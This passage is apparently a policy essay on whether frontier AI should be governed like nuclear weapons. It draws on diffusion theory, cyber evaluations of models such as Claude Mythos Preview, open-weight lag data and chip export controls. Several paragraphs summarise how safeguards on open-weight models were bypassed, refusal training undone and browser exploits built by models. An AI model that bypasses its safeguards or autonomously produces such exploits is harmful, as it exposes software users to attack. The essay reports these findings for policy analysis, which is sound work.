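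Frontier AI has more in common with electricity and chemistry than with fission. It keeps improving, and it has varied uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) mentions querying large bodies of text, writing and debugging software, analysing scientific material and planning multi-step tasks. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that essentially every sector of the economy could use a general-purpose technology. It will take longest to judge whether AI prompts enough further invention, and in 2021 Ding and Dafoe said only that AI was "plausibly" as important as electricity. Still, the critics seem right that AI is general-purpose. By the definition above, they are also right that a leading model is not a weapon, because its developers make it mainly for other purposes.

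### The case for looking at use instead of possession

The critics' argument, combined from several writers, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that a state draws power from such a technology by using it widely and gains much less from having it first. On this view, the proliferation frame measures the wrong thing because it tracks who has the technology.

The best evidence that wide use matters more comes from Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). As summarised in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), Ding argues that long-run growth and national prominence come from the broad adoption of general-purpose technologies across many sectors. He rejects the theory that a country rises by dominating the fast-growing new industries of its day. Ding uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology through a population of users. This differs from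 the spread that worries proliferation theorists, because a country can possess a technology for decades before most of its firms use it.

In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's industrial rise to the gradual spread of iron machine-making and mechanisation through its whole economy, which the Netherlands and France did not match. Historians tend to credit cotton textiles, the spectacular new industry of the period. Later cases in his book follow the same pattern. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States, where machine tools and interchangeable parts spread further, became the leading industrial power. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and much of the chip industry but did not overtake the United States, which put computers to wider use.

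Ding's explanation is mostly about skills. A country needs a few brilliant people to invent a general-purpose technology, but it needs many competent people to use it everywhere. Ding and Dafoe point out that engineering disciplines, such as electrical engineering and computer science, developed after the technologies they serve. These disciplines turned what a few specialists knew into routines that ordinary graduates could learn. American universities adjusted quickly to the demand for computing skills, which helps explain why the United States gained more from computers than its industrial rivals did.

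Ding and Dafoe extend the argument from economies to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect military power only after a long delay, both through many military applications and through the productivity of the factories that supply the army. Electricity fits this pattern. It gave navies searchlights, radio and guns that a central director could fire together, but about half of the British battle fleet still lacked central firing in 1914, some forty years after the first industrial dynamos. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers disliked a device that let people on land give them orders at sea.

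Russia's experience with electricity shows that having a technology early can help a military very little. In 1904 Russian forces were the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat. The military trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical company and few skilled workers. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the means to encrypt their marching orders, so the Germans could read them, and the Germans took 100,000 prisoners in the battle.

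To test whether Russia was simply backward in everything, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which are complex but not general-purpose. Russia kept much closer to Britain here, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some of them as good as any abroad. A submarine fleet needs a small group of specialists, whereas electrification needs electricians throughout the country. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one historical case cannot prove a general theory. Their comparison is also imperfect, since Russia's submarines depended on German engines.

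People who agree that AI is general-purpose can still disagree about how quickly it spreads. In 2018 Horowitz described a scenario in which commercial AI would reach armed forces around the world quickly and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe reply that this depends on what counts as acquiring AI, since an army that buys one dynamo has not electrified its operations. They expect the countries with the strongest civilian industry to stay ahead.

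The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to present-day AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate invention (a new method, such as the language model), innovation (a product built on the method), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use the product) and diffusion (the spread of its use through society). Each stage has its own delays. A company can release a product worldwide in a day, but people still have to change their habits, and firms have to change their procedures. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

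Some of the delay is sensible caution. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep adopting AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and large economic effects to take decades.

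Most of the evidence so far about 2026 fits this account. The United States leads in building models but, as Microsoft's ranking showed, not in using them. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and pay and employment were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

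Government use looks similar. According to a speaker at the Hoover Institution, the US defence department and many other agencies use language models for tasks such as reviewing contracts and navigating personnel rules, and in 2024 the department also agreed a contract with Anthropic to use Claude in classified work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), host Dwarkesh Patel guessed that language models were probably not yet doing anything "mission critical". But Ding's theory is about depth of use, and access is a poor measure of that, since an army could give every clerk a chatbot and still change very little.

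Ding's cases are also less informative about countries that cannot get a technology at all, because the rivals in them could generally buy or copy it and so competed over who would use it best. When war broke out in 1914, Russia lost its imports of high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments and could not make them itself. A country that uses AI only through a foreign company's servers has the same weakness, so for that country it matters who holds the technology, as the proliferation frame assumes.

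### The evidence from Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a general-purpose language model with frontier cybersecurity capabilities. Working on its own, the model found and exploited flaws, unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser.

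The size of this advance depends on which of two skills one looks at. An attacker first has to find a flaw, such as a line of code that lets a program write to the wrong part of memory. The attacker must then write an exploit, an input that uses the flaw to crash the program or, worse, to run the attacker's own code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, treats the two separately.

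The improvement in writing exploits was large. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch points out that sceptics who had called the two models equally good were relying on an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it even once.

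Epoch is less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview's first users up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several other AI tools, which had apparently left little to find.

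The model did not turn every amateur into a skilled hacker either. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users said they needed skilled people to direct it and check its results. But an unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that it found more than earlier models did while needing less detailed instructions, which lowers the barrier to entry, though by less than the first headlines implied.

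An AI that writes exploits resembles a weapon because someone can aim it at a chosen target and do immediate damage. It differs from a warhead in two ways. First, defenders need the same skill, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves engineers from chasing false alarms. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that models like Mythos Preview did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. Second, an exploit stops working on any machine whose owner has installed the fix, whereas a warhead still works after the enemy learns how it is built.

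Mythos Preview therefore doesn't refute the claim that AI is general-purpose, but it shows that this claim is not enough to support the critics' conclusion. Electricity eventually gave armies radar, but only after engineers had spent decades designing and building radar sets. A language model's weights already contain the dangerous skill along with the harmless ones, so anyone who obtains the weights gets both. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that a model usually lacks the context to distinguish a persuasive email for a marketing campaign from one for a fraud, so a developer cannot easily remove the harmful use and keep the other. The paper treats this as a reason to put the main defences outside the model, but it is also a reason to care who has the model, at least when the harm could be very large.

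### Harm without adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delays in AI adoption to organisations, so these delays would hardly slow a criminal working alone. They concede this in their 2026 essay, where they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They say their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability and on how well society prepares, and that it never depended on slow diffusion.

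Slow adoption can even make cyberattacks more dangerous for a while. A hospital has to test a software patch and find a time to shut down the machines that need it, while an attacker only has to find one unpatched machine. If attackers start using a new model within days and hospitals take months, the delay exposes people's medical records to theft, even though it also protects their jobs.

The claim that power comes from wide use is thus well supported for the long-run strength of a national economy or army, but it does not apply to the harm that one holder can do quickly. In Ding and Dafoe's comparison of technologies, Russia could not electrify its army without a broad industrial base, but it could build good submarines with a small corps of specialists. Using a model to break into foreign networks is more like building submarines, because an intelligence agency needs a few experts, some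 chips and the model to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. They reject the comparison with nuclear weapons only for civilian accidents, where they think nuclear power is the better parallel.

### Whether agents will shorten the delays

The historical delays may also be a poor guide to AI. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Either gradual or sudden change could follow a slow start, so average growth figures for early 2026 cannot show which to expect.

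AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and operate other software, are the most plausible reason to expect shorter delays. Factory owners had to move machines and retrain workers before they benefited from electricity. An agent can often use the programs and documents an office already has, and it can write any software that is missing, so it can do some of the complementary work that took people decades with electricity.

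The rise in reported flaws in April and May 2026 suggests how quickly companies can adopt a new model. Those involved had put one to serious use within weeks of receiving it. They had skilled staff, free credits and a task whose results they could check by running an exploit, and few of them had to reorganise anything. A hospital that wants an agent to treat patients has none of those advantages. It still needs evidence that the system is safe, an answer to who is liable for mistakes, and the consent of doctors, who may feel as the navy's captains felt about radio. The delays will probably shrink a great deal in software and much less in medicine. As they shrink, a lead in models turns into a lead in power sooner, and the critics' objection to counting holders becomes weaker.

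### Patel's comparison with industrialisation

Whether to call AI a weapon became a practical question in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Department of War (the renamed defence department) declared the company a supply-chain risk. The economics writer Noah Smith responded with *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, 2026). The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have had every incentive to destroy it.

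In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel replied to Thompson that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to "the process of industrialization itself". The Industrial Revolution also produced terrible weapons, including aerial bombardment, chemical weapons and eventually the nuclear bomb. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses, rather than by giving the state control of every factory. Patel wants the same for AI, with laws against specific destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, and against a government's use of AI for mass surveillance. He also points out that, unlike Thompson's imaginary bomb-maker, Anthropic has half a dozen competitors the government can turn to.

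This is a good argument against treating the whole of AI as a weapon, but it proves less about how to treat the dangerous parts. Nuclear weapons are on Patel's own list, and governments controlled uranium and plutonium rather than relying on a ban on using the weapons, because punishing someone after a nuclear explosion is too late. Cyberattacks are illegal almost everywhere, but that does little to stop attackers whom the police cannot identify or whose governments protect them. A ban on an end use works best when the user is easy to find and the harm is small enough for punishment to come afterwards.

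Patel says he would change his mind if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead was so great that it might take over the world. He would not want that organisation to be a private company. But he expects many competitors, and thinks a large number of developers will be able to match any advance within twelve months. His position therefore depends on a forecast about who will possess these capabilities, which is what the proliferation frame tracks.

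### Which capabilities the frame fits

The weapons-proliferation frame fits a capability better when one new holder can do more harm alone and at short notice, and when others have more difficulty protecting themselves in time. Someone who can write software exploits can do some harm alone and quickly, so the frame partly fits, but only until defenders repair the flaws and use the same capability themselves. Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead, so ordinary progress would have brought other models to the same level by about November 2026. The frame might fit practical help with making a pathogen better, because nobody can repair the human body the way a company patches software, although the maker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

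Other dangerous uses hardly fit the proliferation frame. Patel calculates that an AI model could examine an image from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold annually. The danger is that a government that already has the technology will use it everywhere, so keeping the model from new holders would not help.

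RAND (2026) similarly separates several races between countries, including those to develop artificial general intelligence, to gain military benefit from AI and to adopt AI throughout the economy. A list of who has the best models may be informative about the race to develop artificial general intelligence, but it is a poor guide to the race for adoption. A government could keep the best models from every rival and still fall behind in adoption because its own firms, schools and ministries made little use of them.

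## How AI capability spreads without a uranium equivalent

A government can keep a technology from new holders only if it can withhold something they need. In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear control system as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. They think AI has no such thing, but advocates of controls on AI chips disagree. Both have a point, because training a frontier model takes so many chips that suppliers can refuse them to most of the world, while running a finished model takes too few for suppliers to do that.

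### Why fissile material makes control possible

Uranium is fairly common, but less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion. A bomb-maker typically raises that share to about 90 per cent by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium, the alternative, hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and extract it chemically from the spent fuel. Either method requires an industrial plant that few countries have and that is hard to hide for long.

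The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Those amounts have stayed the same for decades, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy should worry them. Klyman and Piliero (2024) also point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that it is relatively easy to notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border.

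Each bomb also needs its own fissile material, so a state with enough plutonium for one bomb has to produce as much again for a second.

### How an AI capability reaches new holders

Published research is the most open route. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, appeared in a 2017 paper that anyone could read and nobody can unpublish. Readers of such a paper gain a method but still need chips, data and engineers to use it. Secrecy offers limited protection, because rivals who know that something is possible can often work out how to do it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without publishing its full training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, the following January, along with its weights and a description of its training. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight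 Models?*, puts R1 at 130 days behind the first closed model to reach its score.

A developer can avoid much of the work of building a capable model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. The developer gains some of the better model's ability without discovering how to produce it, but still needs a model of its own to start from and chips to train it. The owner of the better model can close accounts that send suspiciously many requests, but it can't remove what the other model has already learned.

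Distillation may also transfer some abilities poorly. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 never got as far as running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if the closed models refuse most requests for such exploits and so leave few good answers to copy, but the test results can't show whether this happened.

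When a developer publishes a model's weights, recipients have the whole model and need only the machines to run it, though they don't get any later improvements that the developer keeps to itself. The developer can't recall the model and, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, can no longer watch for misuse or strengthen the safeguards. Users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

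In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the British and American institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

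Stolen weights are as useful as published ones. The thief may lack the developer's software for running the model efficiently and the staff who know its quirks, but both are replaceable. Unlike a plutonium theft, the theft of weights leaves the victim with its own copy, so the victim may not notice. An intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so the number of holders might rise by only one. A thief who posts the file online turns the theft into an open release. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody put them on the internet about a week later.

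Paid access is the only one of these routes that the original holder can close at will, because customers never receive the weights. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The company could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). R Street's *Model Panic* says the models were unavailable for 18 days. But customers kept whatever they had already produced with the models, including knowledge of any software flaws they had found. They could also switch to GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published within days of the shutdown, a release Lawfare describes as the market's reply.

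### Chips compared with uranium

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest early comparison of compute with uranium in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can share them easily. Compute is easier to control because outsiders can detect it in large amounts, suppliers can withhold it, governments can measure it, and very few companies make the chips.

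The comparison is strongest on the number of suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company. TSMC, for example, relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. By this measure, chips should be easier to withhold than nuclear equipment.

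Horowitz and Kahn reply that this dominance is temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong incentive to catch up. They are probably right that it will end, but it could last many years, since Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

They also cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China as evidence that even tight controls fail. Smuggling on that scale would be disastrous for nuclear control, because a few dozen kilograms of bomb-grade uranium can give a state its first bomb. Extra chips let a country train somewhat larger models or run more copies, but they don't carry it over a comparable threshold. Despite the smuggling, the United States still has several times as much AI computing power as China, yet Chinese developers have produced most of the best open-weight models.

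How easily AI computing can be detected depends on its scale. A frontier training run needs many thousands of chips in a large data centre and enough electricity to supply a town, while a few chips in an office draw no attention. Sastry and colleagues accept this and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

Governments could count chips much as the IAEA counts nuclear material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registries of chips, records of who has held them, auditable receipts for their use and ways to check their location. It concedes that nuclear inspection did not stop North Korea, but still regards the nuclear system as the best precedent available. Chip inspectors would have two problems that nuclear inspectors mostly escape. First, computing capacity is growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch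 Brief*, report that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Second, the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so no threshold like the IAEA's 8 kilograms could stay in force for long.

Chips become outdated within a few years, which helps chip controls work. Uranium-235, by contrast, has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a state can store it indefinitely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the most advanced chips are hard to stockpile. A country that loses access to new ones falls further behind each year, even if it keeps all its existing chips.

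The uranium in a bomb is part of the bomb, but a trained model does not contain the chips used to train it. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips for another model, and the weights can be moved anywhere without them. Making a hundred bombs takes about a hundred times as much fissile material as making one, while keeping a hundred copies of a trained model takes only storage space, plus enough chips for however many copies run at once.

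Hendrycks and colleagues argue that restricting advanced chips would substantially limit what rogue actors can do. This is plausible for training a model from scratch but much less so for running one. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion weights each. At one byte per weight, the file takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so 13 chips are enough to load it. A small company could buy them, and anyone with a credit card can rent them by the hour.

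For some dangerous tasks, running the model costs very little. UK AISI tested models on a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). At the developers' advertised prices, using all of them would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 completed only about a third of the steps on average, and the network had no active defenders.

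Later open-weight models can do more. In an Epoch experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish their security fixes before the repaired browser reaches users, and the model used those fixes to find the flaws. It then made web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers ran the tests offline and gave the model no help. They could not get the same result with Chrome. Chip controls could not prevent someone from buying $1,000 of computing time.

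### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET explains why chip controls can look both promising and futile. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, such as a limit on how many organisations can train the world's best model. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so few organisations can reach the frontier, but the cost of matching any particular past model falls quickly.

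Toner applies this to the nuclear comparison by imagining that bomb-makers needed less uranium every year, at ever lower enrichment. At first, governments could control the material, while a bomb still took large quantities and advanced facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

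A simple calculation shows how long a high training cost can keep an actor out. Suppose that training a model to a certain level costs C₀ today and that the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs C₀ divided by r to the power t. An actor with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C₀/B) / ln(r)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For illustration, take a model that costs $500 million, a cost that falls to a third each year and a group with $5 million to spend. The cost drops to $167 million after one year, $56 million after two, $19 million after three and $6 million after four. The group can afford it after ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years.

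The $500 million is a guess, because developers rarely publish what their newest models cost, but doubling it adds less than eight months to the result. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long chip controls would delay the group. If they make training ten times as expensive for the group, the delay is ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years, which is useful but does not stop the group from eventually training the model.

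The yearly factor matters more, and the evidence for it is patchy. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is the best-known case of a cheaply trained model. *The open weight paradox* gives its reported computing cost as $5.576 million, about one eighteenth of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. These figures imply that the cost fell about fivefold per year. But the DeepSeek-V3 figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and one estimate puts the company's total investment in infrastructure at $1.3 billion.

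Comparing computing operations instead of money avoids some of the accounting problems. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 21 trillion trillion operations to train and DeepSeek-V3 about 3.3 trillion trillion. That is a fall of about 2.8-fold per year, close to the illustrative factor of three. DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch's general index, so the computation needed to match GPT-4 had fallen even faster. If the requirement fell fivefold per year instead of threefold, the group in the example would wait 2.9 years instead of 4.2.

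A more recent pair of models suggests that the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling even faster. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it on Epoch's index with about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and one pair of models can't establish a rate.

This all assumes that the group trains its own model. If a developer or a thief publishes the weights, nobody else has to pay for training. The group then needs only enough chips to run the model, and that requirement also falls over time. A 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year. For anyone who can't afford to train a model, the wait therefore depends mostly on how soon somebody publishes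 a comparable one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

By the latest measurement, from 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models. Raschka took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since, because nobody has released a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

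The estimated lag between open models and the frontier depends heavily on the method. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how long ago the frontier was at a level that the best open model plausibly matched. The average lag was four months when it counted a match unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin, and six months when it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

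The choice of tests matters at least as much. Developers can tune a model to do well on published tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI, which included private tests, estimated that it was about eight months behind. None of these methods covers models that the leading laboratories have not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

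UK AISI compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it on short tasks that each tested a particular skill, and about as well as one released nearly seven months before it on simulated networks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, based on an index of cybersecurity tests.

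| Period or model | What the tests covered | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | UK AISI |
| January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
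| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | About 6 months | CAISI (2026) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days | Raschka |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, while UK AISI's estimate of the lag for hacking shrank. The differences between methods are larger than either change. The lag has remained a matter of months for more than two years. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind two years later.

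An average can hide a longer delay for the most dangerous skills, but even that delay has been short. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, could not complete the hardest exploits in the British and American tests. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, though Mantell and Stewart still put it slightly below Mythos Preview, at 160 points to 165. Toner calls this kind of delay an adaptation buffer because defenders can use it to prepare. Here it lasted about five months, compared with 4.2 years in the cost example.

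### Could the frontier become easier to withhold?

Access to frontier capability could become easier to restrict if the best results depended on running models at great scale. A laboratory might get its most valuable work from thousands of copies of a model reasoning for days, and someone who stole the weights but had only 13 chips could not reproduce that. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If chips for running models stay scarce, their suppliers will have influence over use as well as training, and the comparison with uranium will fit better than it does now.

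This would help with frontier targets, such as limiting who can run a very large automated research programme. It would help less with fixed-capability targets, because the cost of a particular task keeps falling and a criminal who needs one working exploit does not need to run thousands of copies of a model. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents.

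Better security would make theft harder and is probably worth having for that reason alone, but the open models that trail the frontier by a few months are available because their developers chose to publish them. Developers can change that policy. Meta's Llama 3.1 was the leading open model, but Epoch lists the company's 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba publishes many of its models but has not published Qwen3-Max. Amazon, by contrast, published Ergo.

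If every developer near the frontier stopped publishing, the wait for everyone else could lengthen from months to the years given in the cost calculation. But all of them would have to stop, because a single company that publishes a model supplies everyone who wants a copy. By contrast, a state that secretly sells enriched uranium can supply enough for a few bombs before it runs out.

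## What the nuclear arguments assume and whether AI supplies it

Open-weight models put near-frontier capabilities within almost anyone's reach after a few months, so it matters what new holders are likely to do with them. Waltz and Sagan each predicted what new holders of nuclear weapons would do. Waltz's prediction depends mostly on facts about the bomb, few of which hold for AI. Sagan's, in *More Will Be Worse*, depends on facts about large organisations, and these apply to AI companies about as well as to air forces.

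### Weapons that do have to fight their like

Waltz's optimism starts from Bernard Brodie's remark that "weapons that do not have to fight their like do not become useless" when better ones appear. A state with a small force therefore has little need to keep up with its rivals. Waltz quotes the political scientist William Fox, who wrote that with an absolute weapon "arguments based on relative advantage lose their point".

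China was Waltz's hardest case. By one estimate from 1979, it had at most 160 medium- and intermediate-range missiles of doubtful accuracy and 80 obsolete bombers, and the Soviet Union had almost certainly located nearly all of them. Waltz thought this force was enough to deter an attack, because a Soviet leader would risk losing Vladivostok, and possibly Moscow, if the attack missed any of them.

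Unlike nuclear weapons, most AI systems have to compete with each other. Attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws, but the competition extends to business and research too. A company whose model falls behind loses customers to the leader, even though its model works as well as it did the day before. In research, a lead could grow, since a laboratory with a stronger model may produce the next one sooner. Competitors therefore have to watch what their rivals have and try to match it. Quantity also matters, because a laboratory with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments, whereas a state gains nothing from having more warheads than it needs.

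Brodie's remark does hold for help with making a pathogen, because the pathogen stays dangerous whatever newer models can do. But a contagious disease is a poor deterrent for a small state, which would have to keep its own people from catching it. Cyberattacks are also hard to use as deterrents, because if a government reveals the software flaw it plans to use, its enemy will repair it, and if it keeps the flaw secret, the enemy may not believe the threat.

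In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon asks whether AI could cancel the nuclear deterrents that states already have. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match or outdo people at most mental work, though Fearon uses the term for anything from current models to superintelligence. To undo nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to let a state destroy almost all of an enemy's weapons in one strike or stop almost all of those the enemy launched. Fearon thinks neither is likely, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand, against an enemy who could add decoys, hide weapons or smuggle them in. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear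 weapons make it very hard to invade, and he expects that to remain true even if the United States gets AGI first.

If Fearon is right, AI does not protect a country from conquest the way a nuclear bomb does. He expects it to help armies much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, by improving their chances against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Such an advantage lasts until the opponent catches up. A small country with a strong model might have better software and targeting, but a larger neighbour with a similar model could still conquer it.

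### Whether leaders can foresee the damage

Waltz thought that nuclear weapons make miscalculation difficult, because even a rough estimate of the damage is enough to deter a leader. The consequences of conventional war are harder to foresee. Waltz cites the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed that the best way to prevent a fight would be for each side to know exactly how strong the other is, but that they often learn this only by fighting.

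AI is closer to Simmel's description. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because the important progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. Kreps considers this uncertainty more dangerous than AGI itself. She compares it to the uncertainty between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster progress could be safer, as long as rivals can see it, because it would shorten the uncertain period. She also expects AGI to help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

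This requires competitors to disclose test results and the scale of their training, and Kreps admits that a government doing so may lose out to one that hides its work. It also assumes that developers know what their systems can do, but sometimes they do not, as OpenAI found out in July 2026.

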